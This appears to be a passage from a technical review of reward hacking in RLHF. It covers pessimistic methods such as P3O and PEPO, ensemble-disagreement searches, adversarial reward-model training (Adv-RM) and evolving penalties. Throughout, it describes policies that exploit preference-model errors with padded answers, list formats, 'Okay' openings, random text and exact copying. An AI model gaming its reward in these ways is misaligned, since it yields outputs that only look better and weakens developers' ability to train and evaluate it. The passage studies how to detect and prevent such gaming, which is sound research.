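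Ensembles help only where their members make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues found that they reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because all the members can share a failure. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much protection remains. If each of $J$ models has error variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, the error variance of their average is

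$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, five models reduce the variance to $0.6\,\sigma^2$, and a hundred reduce it only to $0.505\,\sigma^2$. The shared part of the error also does not affect how much the models disagree. If every model overrates lists by one point, the scores are the same as if the models were right and lists were one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can distinguish these cases using the scores alone.

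PEPO, a more recent method from Barla and colleagues, builds pessimism into training by applying the lowest-score rule to DPO. It splits the comparisons into disjoint subsets and trains one policy on each. After a correction that puts these policies on a common scale, the final policy gives each response a probability proportional to the lowest that any of them gives it. To sample from the final policy, PEPO draws a response from one of the trained policies and is less likely to accept it the further the lowest probability falls below that policy's own, so it rarely accepts a response that only one policy makes likely. When the policies give high probability to few of the same responses, PEPO needs many draws, so it can also approximate the rule token by token.

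For tabular policies and Bradley-Terry preferences, Barla and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons PEPO needs depends on how well the data cover the target policy, not all the other policies. Unlike χPO, PEPO can be run without knowing which policy generated the data.

If pessimism works, a KL penalty should become less necessary. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that, with a reward model fine-tuned to be pessimistic, a policy trained without a KL penalty did better than one trained with it. With the original reward model, training without the penalty led to reward hacking.

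### Why plain pessimism fails in a game

In a preference game, plain pessimism means maximising the policy's worst win rate over all opponents and all models in the set:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \min_{p \in \mathcal P}\; p(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Ye and colleagues analysed this objective with log-odds as the payoff and a KL penalty for both players. They also analysed a version that lowers each estimated preference by an uncertainty bonus. The bonus is large if two models that make nearly the same predictions on the data can still make different predictions for that pair. The first version gives a tighter guarantee and needs no uncertainty estimate for individual pairs, but the second is easier to approximate in practice.

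Both versions need data that cover the right comparisons. Cui and Du's earlier condition, unilateral coverage, requires data on the equilibrium policy against every possible opponent. Ye and colleagues relax it by letting a well-covered opponent stand in for a poorly covered one, which loosens the guarantee by an amount that depends on how much weaker the substitute is. Gupta and colleagues argue that neither unilateral coverage nor a similar relaxation of it gives a useful guarantee when a response is entirely missing from the data.

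The example has three responses. The data establish that $y_1$ always beats $y_2$ but contain no comparison with $y_3$. The table gives the probability that the policy's response wins, where $a$ and $b$ can take any value from 0 to 1.

| Policy's response | Against $y_1$ | Against $y_2$ | Against $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y_1$ | 1/2 | 1 | $a$ |
| $y_2$ | 0 | 1/2 | $b$ |
| $y_3$ | $1-a$ | $1-b$ | 1/2 |

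Suppose the policy plays $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ with probabilities $\pi_1$, $\pi_2$ and $\pi_3$, and there is no KL penalty. If the opponent always plays $y_3$, the least favourable model has $a = b = 0$. The policy then scores only when it also plays $y_3$, so its win rate is $\pi_3/2$. If the opponent always plays $y_1$, the least favourable model has $a = 1$ and the win rate is $\pi_1/2$.

The guaranteed win rate is therefore at most the smaller of $\pi_1/2$ and $\pi_3/2$. Since $\pi_1 + \pi_3 \le 1$, it can't exceed 1/4, and only $\pi_1 = \pi_3 = 1/2$ can reach that value. This policy does reach it, because its win rate is $3/4 - a/2$ against $y_1$, $1 - b/2$ against $y_2$ and $1/4 + a/2$ against $y_3$, and none of these falls below 1/4 for any $a$ and $b$. The pessimistic policy therefore outputs $y_3$ half the time, although the data contain no information about it.

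This happens because the least favourable model underrates $y_3$ when the policy plays it and overrates it when the opponent does. The policy's only safe reply to $y_3$ is $y_3$ itself, since antisymmetry fixes that comparison at one half without any data. The problem remains when the preference model is based on scores, because a reward model can put $y_3$ above or below both other responses, and so both of the least favourable cases are still possible. Pessimistic RLHF avoids $y_3$ because it has no opponent that can choose $y_3$.

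If people actually prefer $y_1$ to $y_3$ 90% of the time, the pessimistic policy wins 30% of its comparisons with $y_1$. With 99 uncovered responses instead of one, by the same argument, the policy puts 1% of its probability on $y_1$ and 1% on each uncovered response. If $y_1$ beats all of them 90% of the time, the policy's win rate against it is about 10%. Uncovered responses vastly outnumber covered ones in language, although a KL penalty would limit the damage by penalizing the opponent for rare responses too. Training without pessimism can be even worse here, because the fitted model may happen to predict wrongly that $y_3$ wins.

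### Restricting the opponent to covered responses

Gupta and colleagues restrict the opponent, but not the policy, to responses that the data cover. In the example, this removes the last column of the table. A policy that always answers $y_1$ then wins at least half the time against every remaining opponent. Giving $y_3$ any probability lowers this guarantee, because $y_3$ might lose every comparison with $y_1$.

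For language models, coverage is a matter of degree. Let $\pi_{\text{data}}$ be the policy that wrote the responses in the preference data. Gupta and colleagues count policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ as covered if, for any two models $p_1$ and $p_2$ in the uncertainty set,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi'}\big[(p_1 - p_2)^2\big] \;\le\; C\;\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}\big[(p_1-p_2)^2\big],$$

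where each $p$ is the model's preference for $y$ over $y'$. Models that agree on the data must then also nearly agree about the responses of covered policies. It is enough that a policy gives no response more than $\sqrt C$ times as often as $\pi_{\text{data}}$ does. With $C = 100$, a response that makes up 1% of the data can make up 10% of a covered policy's answers.

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that solves the restricted pessimistic game without a KL penalty. If the uncertainty set contains the true preference, then against every covered policy $\pi$

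$$P(\hat\pi \succ \pi) \;\ge\; \tfrac12 - 2\sqrt{C\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ bounds how much any two models in the set disagree, on average over pairs of responses from $\pi_{\text{data}}$. The earlier guarantee for equilibrium policies used a worst-case error instead.

The proof compares $\hat\pi$ with the equilibrium policy of the true game among covered policies. The set of models contains the true preference, so the true win rate of $\hat\pi$ is at least its pessimistic win rate. No policy has a better pessimistic guarantee than $\hat\pi$. The true equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons with covered opponents, and a model in the set can underestimate that win rate by at most $\sqrt C$ times the root-mean-square disagreement on the data.

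With $C = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the guaranteed win rate is only 0.1. A disagreement between two probabilities never exceeds one, so its square is never larger than the disagreement itself. The last step of the proof therefore doesn't need the factor of 2, and removing it raises the guarantee to 0.3. If the models disagree by 0.01 on every pair, the root-mean-square form gives 0.48.

The restricted game avoids the impossibility result of Huang and colleagues by offering a weaker guarantee, one that doesn't cover opponents that use responses missing from the data. In their example, people are evenly split between $y_1$ and $y_2$, and the data omit $y_3$. A policy that always answers $y_1$ satisfies the restricted guarantee even if people always prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. Like a KL penalty, the restriction can keep the policy away from a better answer.

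A simpler way to restrict the opponent is to let both players choose from a small sample of responses. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) draws $N$ responses from the reference policy, compares every pair with the learned preference model, and solves the game among these $N$ by linear programming. The method uses no pessimism. With 64 samples, a one-in-a-million response almost never enters the game, but a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time enters it for 47% of prompts. If errors in the preference model make that response beat every other sample, the solution gives it all the probability.

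### From the theorem to P3O

Gupta and colleagues turn the restricted game into a training algorithm, Pessimistic Preference-based Policy Optimization (P3O). The policy and a moving average of its past versions start as the reference policy, and the preference model $p$ starts as $\hat P$. Each training step works as follows.

1. The algorithm forms the opponent as a geometric mixture of the moving average $\bar\pi$ and the data policy, $\pi_{\text{mix}} \propto \bar\pi^{\,1-\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{data}}^{\,\alpha}$.
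2. The policy and the opponent answer the same prompts, and the current preference model compares their answers.
3. A gradient step moves the policy in the direction that raises

$$p(\pi \succ \pi_{\text{mix}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y'\sim\pi_{\text{data}}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\hat P, p)\big].$$

4. A gradient step moves the preference model in the direction that lowers the same quantity. The model becomes less favourable to the policy's answers, while the $\lambda$ term keeps it near $\hat P$ on responses like those in the data. (The paper prints this term with a minus sign, which would instead reward the model for moving away from $\hat P$.)
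5. The moving average takes in 0.25% of the new policy.

Several approximations separate this algorithm from the theorem. A language model's covered policies are hard to list, so the derivation replaces the limit on the opponent with a KL penalty towards the reference and data policies. The best opponent then has an exact formula, but substituting it puts a logarithm around an average over responses, which makes gradients estimated from small samples biased. Gupta and colleagues therefore maximise a simpler upper bound on the pessimistic win rate, the win rate against a chosen opponent. Raising this bound doesn't necessarily raise the pessimistic win rate, because the bound is exact only for the best opponent and the algorithm uses the moving average instead.

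The uncertainty set also becomes a penalty. First, a penalty on the preference-data loss replaces the hard limit on that loss. Then a penalty on distance from $\hat P$ replaces the first penalty, so training no longer has to load the preference data. This works if $\hat P$ is accurate on responses from the data policy.

The example with a good and a bad response shows what the adversarial step does. The fitted model gives the bad response a 0.9 probability of beating the good one. Suppose the policy currently gives the bad response ten percentage points more often than the opponent does, and the preference model adjusts fully before the policy changes again. If a share $d$ of the responses in the data are bad, the adjusted preference $p$ satisfies

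$$0.9 - p = k\,p(1-p), \qquad k = \frac{0.1}{2\lambda\,d(1-d)}.$$

| Share of bad responses in the data | Adjusted preference for the bad response, λ = 32 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.88 |
| 0.1% | 0.51 |
| 0.01% | 0.06 |
| None | 0 |

The model's preference for the bad response weakens only where data are scarce. At 1%, almost all of that preference remains. This kind of pessimism doesn't correct a bias that appears consistently in the data, such as a preference for long answers in a dataset full of them.

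The adjustment also depends on how much the policy differs from the opponent. The win rate between two identical policies is always 50%, so the model can't lower the payoff when they match. With $\alpha = 0$, the opponent is only a recent average of the policy, so the two become identical once the policy stops changing. The model's predictions then return to $\hat P$ wherever the data cover the comparison. In this idealised case, P3O delays the exploitation of comparisons with little data more than it prevents it. A positive $\alpha$ would keep the opponent closer to the data.

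All the reported language-model runs used $\alpha = 0$, which Gupta and colleagues selected on both tasks after trying values up to 0.5. They explain that $\alpha$ made little difference because the reference and data policies were similar. This is a good reason for the original objective, which mixes those two policies. It is weaker for the algorithm, which replaces one of them with the moving average, because that average can drift away from both. The experiments therefore support combining an adversarial preference model with self-play, but provide little evidence about restricted opponents.

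### What the experiments found

Gupta and colleagues tested the restriction in a small simulation. They drew 500 pairs from three responses, with $y_3$ making up between 0% and 20% of the samples, and searched a grid of policies, opponents and preference models. The restricted method was the most reliable when $y_3$ was rare and people disliked it. When people liked $y_3$, methods without pessimism could do better, since even a few comparisons pointed them towards it. The simulation gave pessimism an advantage by using the smallest uncertainty set that contained the true preference, which a developer can't know.

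The language-model experiments covered two tasks.

| | TL;DR summaries | Anthropic helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise a Reddit post | Write the assistant's next turn in a dialogue |
| Policy | T5, 770 million parameters | PaLM-based, 8 billion |
| Preference and reward models | T5, 3 billion | PaLM-based, 8 billion |
| λ for P3O | 32 | 64 |
| Evaluator's instruction | Prefer very short, high-quality summaries | Choose the more helpful response |

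The baselines were DPO, Nash-EMA and REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm used here with a reward model. Another method, PRPO, replaces P3O's pairwise preference model with Bradley-Terry scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash compared each policy's answers with the reference policy's in both orders, and its verdicts also determined each method's settings. On summaries, the best $\beta$ was 1 for DPO and 0.1 for REINFORCE. P3O and PRPO used $\beta = 0.00001$, which is too small to restrain the policy noticeably.

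The training curves show preference hacking, with Gemini replacing human judges. When measured by the fitted preference models, every method kept improving, and REINFORCE did better than the pessimistic methods. When Gemini judged the summaries, P3O and PRPO reached higher win rates than the baselines and kept them, while DPO declined with longer training. When REINFORCE ran on summaries with $\beta$ at 0.01 or 0.001, its win rate under the training model stayed close to 100%, while its results as judged by Gemini steadily worsened.

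The answers also differed in length and format, which can be measured without a judge. On helpfulness, REINFORCE and Nash-EMA wrote answers about 40–50% longer than those of P3O and PRPO. Nearly all of REINFORCE's answers and more than half of Nash-EMA's were lists, while P3O and PRPO stayed closer to the share of lists in the preference data. In one dialogue, the user only thanks the assistant for a photo of a lake. P3O replies that the user is welcome, whereas Nash-EMA writes a paragraph about the Caspian Sea and REINFORCE begins a list of reasons why another lake is impressive. On summaries, all three baselines wrote longer texts, while the pessimistic methods settled at the average length of the preferred summaries.

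The paper is less clear about how far the pessimistic policies moved from the reference policy. According to its discussion of summaries, REINFORCE had the lower KL divergence, but according to a figure caption, the pessimistic methods did.

P3O did better than PRPO, which Gupta and colleagues take as evidence for using general preference models instead of scores. The comparison is unusually well matched, because both payoffs came from the same kind of network and the same human choices, and both policies were trained with the same algorithm. But Gemini was the only judge of quality, and because the test didn't vary the amount of data, it can't show whether pairwise models lose their advantage when labels are scarce.

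### When the evaluator shares the payoff's bias

The exception to P3O's lead was Nash-EMA on helpfulness. Its win rate over the reference policy was similar to P3O's, and it beat P3O and PRPO in direct comparisons. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to Gemini favouring long answers, as the training model did. When they repeated the evaluation with an instruction to prefer helpful answers that are not too wordy, P3O and PRPO won far more often against Nash-EMA.

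The second evaluation shows that the ranking depends on the instruction, but it doesn't show which instruction matches what people want. Some of Nash-EMA's extra text may have been useful. For summaries, the evaluator was told from the start to prefer very short texts, which favoured the methods that wrote the shortest ones. In one sample post, a runner describes knee and pelvic pain after having a baby. Nash-EMA's summary mentions the baby, while the shorter P3O and PRPO summaries leave it out. A doctor would want to know about the baby, but an evaluator that favours brevity might still choose the shorter summaries.

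Developers often treat the gap between the training model's win rate and a second judge's as the amount of preference hacking. The gap is in fact a difference between two errors:

$$\hat P - P_{\text{judge}} = (\hat P - P) - (P_{\text{judge}} - P).$$

Suppose people are evenly split between padded and plain answers, but the preference model used in training prefers the padded ones 70% of the time, an error of 20 points. If a judge model with a similar bias prefers them 65% of the time, the two models differ by only 5 points. A judge instructed to avoid wordiness might prefer them 40% of the time, a difference of 30 points. Close agreement between the two win rates can therefore mean either that the payoff is accurate or that both models have a similar bias.

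Changing the instruction can expose a bias only if someone already suspects it. Length and lists are easy to measure, but a shared preference for confident wording or a particular way of arguing could go unnoticed. Afrin and Shihab prove that when a single stronger judge is the standard, its random error looks exactly like an error shared by all the models it evaluates. They recommend two standards whose errors are independent, such as an exact check of correctness and a separate judge, rather than two closely related language models. Helpfulness has no exact check, so for Nash-EMA's long answers the second standard would have to be human readers, which Gupta and colleagues' evaluation did not include.

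## Finding and correcting the preference model's errors

KL penalties, bounded payoffs and pessimism limit the harm that a wrong preference model can do, but they don't provide new evidence about what people prefer. Correcting the model usually takes new labels, and labelling pairs at random rarely finds the errors that matter. In the earlier example with 1,000 responses, where the model wrongly favours the worst one, only 0.2% of the pairs are wrong, so a random sample of 1,000 pairs would include about two wrong ones.

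A policy in training finds such errors quickly because it is rewarded for exploiting them. Formenti and colleagues, who made the √K argument about how many labels a pairwise model needs, use the same kind of search to choose which comparisons to label. Their method is a game in which one player sees the other's answer.

### When one player answers first

In the preference game of Munos and colleagues, neither player sees the other's answer. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* changes the order of play. A leader $\pi$ answers the prompt, and a follower $\omega$ reads the prompt and that answer before writing an alternative. Without KL penalties, the objective is

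$$\max_\pi \min_\omega\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\; y'\sim\omega(\cdot\mid x,y)}\big[\hat P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big].$$

The leader gains nothing by randomizing among answers, because the follower sees the chosen answer before replying. The leader's best choice is the answer that scores highest against the strongest reply to it.

This changes how errors in the payoff affect the solution. In the slight false cycle from earlier, people prefer $y_1$, but the model gives the worst response, $y_3$, a 51% chance of beating it. The equilibrium policy of the simultaneous game answers $y_3$ 49% of the time. In the sequential game, the leader always answers $y_1$, the response people prefer, because $y_1$ has at least a 49% chance of beating any alternative, while $y_2$ and $y_3$ each face an alternative that they beat only 10% of the time.

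The follower then replies with $y_3$. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* proposes using the follower after training to improve the leader's answers, but here that step would replace the best response with the worst. The order of play doesn't help against the false winner either, because the model gives $y_3$ at least an even chance against every response, so the leader chooses it.

### A game about disagreement

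Formenti and colleagues keep the leader and the follower but replace the payoff. They train five preference models on separate data and pay the follower for the variance of the five predictions:

$$\min_\pi \max_\omega\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x,y,y')\big], \qquad \mathrm{Var}(x,y,y') = \frac15\sum_{i=1}^5\big(\hat P_i(y\succ y') - \bar P(y\succ y')\big)^2,$$

where $\bar P$ is the average prediction. If the models give the leader's answer a 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 probability of winning, the average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.136. If all five predict 0.6, the variance is zero. Pessimistic methods use disagreement within an ensemble to lower the payoff of uncertain responses, whereas this game uses it to find comparisons worth labelling.

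One training step works as follows.

1. The leader writes four answers to each of four prompts.
2. The follower reads each answer and writes four alternatives to it, which makes 64 pairs in total.
3. The five preference models, which stay fixed, judge every pair.
4. A gradient step makes alternatives with high variance more likely, and another makes leader answers that invite high variance less likely. After a warm-up, the follower's learning rate is 2.5 times the leader's, so that it can keep up with changes in the leader's answers.

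Both players also incur a KL penalty for moving away from their starting models. For tabular policies, Formenti and colleagues prove that the game with this penalty has one equilibrium and that the last policies converge to it at a geometric rate. The penalty was very weak in the experiments. Its weight was 0.0005 and the payoff was four times the variance, so an alternative that raised the variance from 0.005 to 0.014 would become about $e^{72}$ times as likely at equilibrium. The 500 training steps probably limited the search more than the penalty did.

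Training the leader as well seems to keep the follower's answers useful. On IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, the follower satisfied every requirement in 35.1% of prompts when the leader was also trained, compared with 28.3% when the leader stayed fixed. Formenti and colleagues suggest that a follower trained against a fixed leader learns tricks that work only on that leader's answers.

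### How well disagreement predicts error

The search is useful only if the models disagree where they are wrong. To test this, Formenti and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, label 89,625 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback in place of human labellers. Each preference model had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from about 10,000 of these labels. On 37,614 held-out pairs, the models' average prediction agreed with DeepSeek-V4-Flash 75.7% of the time.

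They then sorted the held-out pairs into ten equal groups by variance. The ensemble's accuracy fell steadily from 92.0% in the group with the least disagreement to 59.4% in the group with the most. A randomly chosen error had higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Disagreement is therefore a moderate signal of error. The top group had an error rate of 40.6%, compared with 24.3% overall, but it contained only a sixth of all errors. Some of these errors may also be harmless. The judge gave one verdict per held-out pair, so a close comparison counts as an error about half the time, even if the ensemble correctly predicts a near-tie.

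### What the search found

After training, the leader and follower answered prompts that neither they nor the preference models had seen. Formenti and colleagues flagged a pair if its variance was high enough to rank in the top 10% of pairs from the untrained models. They sampled 1,600 pairs from each source, asked the judge about each pair 11 times, in random order, and counted an error when the majority of its answers contradicted the ensemble's average prediction.

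| | Untrained leader and follower | Trained leader and follower |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance | 0.0051 | 0.0139 |
| Flagged pairs | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| Flagged pairs with a confirmed error, as a share of all pairs | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| The same, where the judge's preference exceeded 80% | 2.6% | 7.0% |
| All pairs with an error, flagged or not | 34.3% | 19.4% |
| Errors among flagged pairs | about 44% | 29.7% |

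The search more than doubled the share of generated pairs that were both flagged and wrong. But the untrained models produced more errors overall, and most of these went unflagged. This may be because two answers from the same untrained model are often close in quality, so the ensemble easily ranks them in the wrong order, while some of the trained follower's alternatives are plainly worse.

The last row of the table matters most for labelling costs. Its figure for the untrained models follows from the rows above, since 4.4 is about 44% of 10. People who labelled 100 flagged pairs would find about 44 errors if the pairs came from the untrained models and 30 if they came from the trained ones. In this experiment, training the two players reduced the amount of text that had to be generated to find errors, but not the number of labels needed. Generating text is usually much cheaper than human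 labelling, so a developer could find more errors per label by generating more pairs from the untrained models and labelling only the flagged ones.

The search might still find errors that ordinary sampling would never reach, which would justify the extra training, but the experiment doesn't measure this. Formenti and colleagues also didn't retrain the preference models on the errors they found, and they say it is not yet known whether doing so makes the models harder to exploit. They acknowledge that their models are small and that the judge may be biased.

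### The leader as a policy

The leader was competitive as an ordinary policy. The judge preferred its answers 54.9% of the time against a policy trained by Nash learning, and 50.7% of the time against a leader trained on the preference payoff. All three started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained on the same 2,000 prompts.

This is surprising because the ensemble-variance payoff does not reward quality. An answer that all five models score equally low reduces the leader's payoff as little as one they all score equally high. Formenti and colleagues conjecture that resisting disagreement among the models, together with the KL penalty, preserves the starting model's abilities.

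The comparison has no entry for the starting model, so it can't show whether the leader improved or the Nash policy got worse. The training also differed, since the two baselines took 63 steps and wrote at most 512 tokens per answer, while the ensemble-variance leader took 500 steps and could write up to 1,500. With 500 test prompts, the standard error can reach 2.2 points.

### Winning by copying

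A search for errors optimises a measure too, and training can exploit that measure. Formenti and colleagues show this with another natural measure of uncertainty, the closeness of the average prediction to one half:

$$U(x,y,y') = \tfrac12 - \big|\bar P(y\succ y') - \tfrac12\big|.$$

On the held-out pairs, $U$ predicted errors better than variance did. It ranked an error above a correct prediction 71% of the time, and the preference model was wrong on 47.5% of the pairs in the top tenth by $U$.

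As a payoff, however, $U$ would be useless. The follower sees the leader's answer and can copy it word for word, whatever the leader writes. Antisymmetry makes every model predict exactly 1/2 for two identical answers, so copying gives $U$ its highest possible value, yet the resulting pairs contain no error to correct. This is an extremal Goodhart failure because ordinary response pairs almost never contain exact copies, which is also why the held-out test couldn't reveal the problem.

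Variance avoids this exploit because it measures how far the models differ from one another. When all five predict 1/2 for a copy, the variance is zero, the lowest possible payoff. Near-copies could still be a problem, because PairRM sometimes strongly preferred one of two answers that meant the same thing. If five models did this but disagreed about which answer was better, the follower could get a high payoff from differences in wording that don't matter to readers.

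### Errors that every model shares

Like the ensembles used for pessimism, this game can't detect an error that all its models share. If $P$ is the true preference for a pair, the average squared error of the five models splits into two parts:

$$\frac15\sum_{i=1}^5(\hat P_i - P)^2 = \mathrm{Var} + (\bar P - P)^2.$$

The follower is rewarded only for the first part, so training does not push it to write pairs that all five models misjudge in the same way. The leader may even move towards answers that the models misjudge together, because its reward is the same whether their agreement is right or wrong.

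The five models in the experiment had separate training prompts, but they started from the same language model and learned from the same judge. Any bias in the judge would therefore appear in all five models and in the evaluation. Even on the group of held-out pairs where the models disagreed least, their average prediction contradicted the judge 8% of the time.

### Training a reward model against an attacker

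Retraining on the errors found is the step that the ensemble-variance game leaves untested. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, took it with reward models. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacking policy on the scores of two reward models. The attacker maximises

$$r_1(x,y) - \lambda\,r_2(x,y),$$

provided that $r_1$, the model under attack, scores the response above the average for ordinary responses to the prompt. The weight $\lambda$ is usually above 1, so a low score from $r_2$ counts for more than a high score from $r_1$.

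Unlike variance, this objective targets responses that the attacked model overrates, which are the ones a policy would exploit. It also lets Adv-RM label new preference pairs without human input, by recording each successful attack as the rejected response and an ordinary response with a good score as the preferred one. Adv-RM then trains a new reward model from scratch on the original data plus about 1,000 of these pairs.

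The automatic labels are right only if the responses are bad. Bukharin and colleagues checked this with a larger reward model in place of human judgement. On 128 prompts, the attacked model scored the attack responses above average in every case, while the larger model scored them about two standard deviations or more below the average ordinary response. The attack also succeeded over 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one with 340 billion parameters. These models gave high scores to responses with no punctuation and others with random text in the middle.

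Disagreement between the two models indicated low quality only for such extreme responses. Its correlation with the larger model's quality scores was −0.70 on the attacks but −0.05 on ordinary responses. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that subtracting disagreement from the reward throughout policy training would mostly add noise.

After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer worked. Bukharin and colleagues report that policy training could then run for three times as many steps without showing reward hacking. Exploitation therefore fell, or at least started later. The reward model may still have errors after the attack fails, because the attacker can't find a bad response that both models score highly.

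### Fresh labels on the current policy's responses

A developer can also use ordinary policy training to expose the errors, then ask people to label the policy's responses. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled them in place of people. They then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on the labels and a 410-million-parameter policy on the new model's scores.

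In the first round, the true score (from the 7-billion-parameter model) fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive beyond that point. Most methods improved little after the third round, and all of them still over-optimised slightly.

Pooling the labels from every round worked best, but it also gave the reward model four times as much data by the end. Another variant trained each new reward model on only the latest 1,000 labels, no more than the first round used, and it also avoided the collapse. So part of the benefit came from which responses were labelled, not just how many.

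Policies also did best when each round restarted from the original model. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with a new reward model. A policy that has learned to exploit one reward model is hard to repair with a better one. Self-play methods such as SPPO may have the same problem, because they continue from the previous policy by design.

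In preference games, finding errors also depends on which responses are compared with each other. In the false-winner example, a majority of ten labels comparing $y_1$ with $y_3$ would favor $y_1$ 99.8% of the time, and correcting that comparison is enough to restore the right equilibrium. But if the policy answers $y_3$ 99% of the time and writes both responses in each pair, only 2% of the pairs compare $y_3$ with anything else. Once it always answers $y_3$, no new label can reveal the mistake. Comparing the current policy's responses with those of the reference policy would avoid this.

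### Penalties that change during training

A cheaper approach leaves the reward model as it is and corrects the payoff around it. Baldo and colleagues, who observed the spread of "Okay" and "galactic", developed a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour. It can add one penalty at a time to a list, and a smaller language model checks every response against the whole list. The training reward becomes

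$$r(x,y) - 0.5\times(\text{number of penalties that } y \text{ triggers}).$$

The method drops a penalty from the list once no sampled response triggers it. It needs no human labels, but an LLM must judge every response.

| | Reward model alone, best and final | With evolving penalties, best and final |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | 3.69 and 3.37 | 3.92 and 3.80 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench Creative Writing) | 58.9 and 54.8 | 62.1 and 60.5 |

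Exploitation fell, although the scores still dropped slightly after their peak. GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, so its judgements could favour the behaviour the penalties encouraged. With Kimi-K3 as the judge, the final counselling score was still higher with penalties (4.06) than without them (3.54).

The penalties address a habit only after it has appeared. Replies beginning with "Okay" kept becoming more common at the same rate until a penalty targeted them. Twenty penalties were added to the list during the counselling run, and the list tended to grow because some habits persisted at low rates.

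### When exploitation moves elsewhere

The same researchers then tried to correct the reward model itself by building about 15,000 new pairs and adding them to the original 30,000 or so. In each new pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and the rejected reply triggered at least one. A policy trained on the new reward model hacked it too, and the benchmark score again rose and then fell. The policy developed mostly different habits from those in the first run. The reward model's accuracy on test data barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and so reflected neither the correction nor the remaining weaknesses.

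The way the pairs were built may explain part of this. Each preferred reply also had to score in the top quarter under the old reward model, so the new data repeated that model's other preferences, including any mistaken ones that no penalty yet covered. Human labels on the same replies might have corrected more errors. Adv-RM's errors were probably also easier to remove, because random text is bad even in a single response, while opening with "Okay" is harmful only when most replies do it.

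Penalties can create a new target. Subtracting 0.5 for a habit is the same, apart from a constant, as adding 0.5 for avoiding it. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that an easily earned bonus can displace the main goal. They rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for correct answers to mathematical problems and added a bonus for short ones. The model solved 22% of the problems within four attempts, compared with 58% when only correct answers could earn the bonus. A counselling policy could likewise avoid every penalty by writing short, empty replies, though there is no sign of this in the benchmark scores.

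All three corrections were tested with reward scores, not in a preference game. Penalties would carry over easily if both players paid them:

$$\hat P(y\succ y') - \lambda h(y) + \lambda h(y'),$$

where $h$ is 1 if a response shows the unwanted habit and 0 otherwise. In the false-winner example, suppose $y_3$ owes its one-point lead to padding that the judge recognises. With $\lambda = 0.02$, its payoff against $y_1$ falls from 0.51 to 0.49, and the equilibrium policy always answers $y_1$. Shrinking the model's estimates towards one half could not do this. A false winner with a 99% learned preference would need a penalty about 25 times as large, and a judge that wrongly flagged $y_1$ could do just as much damage as the original error.
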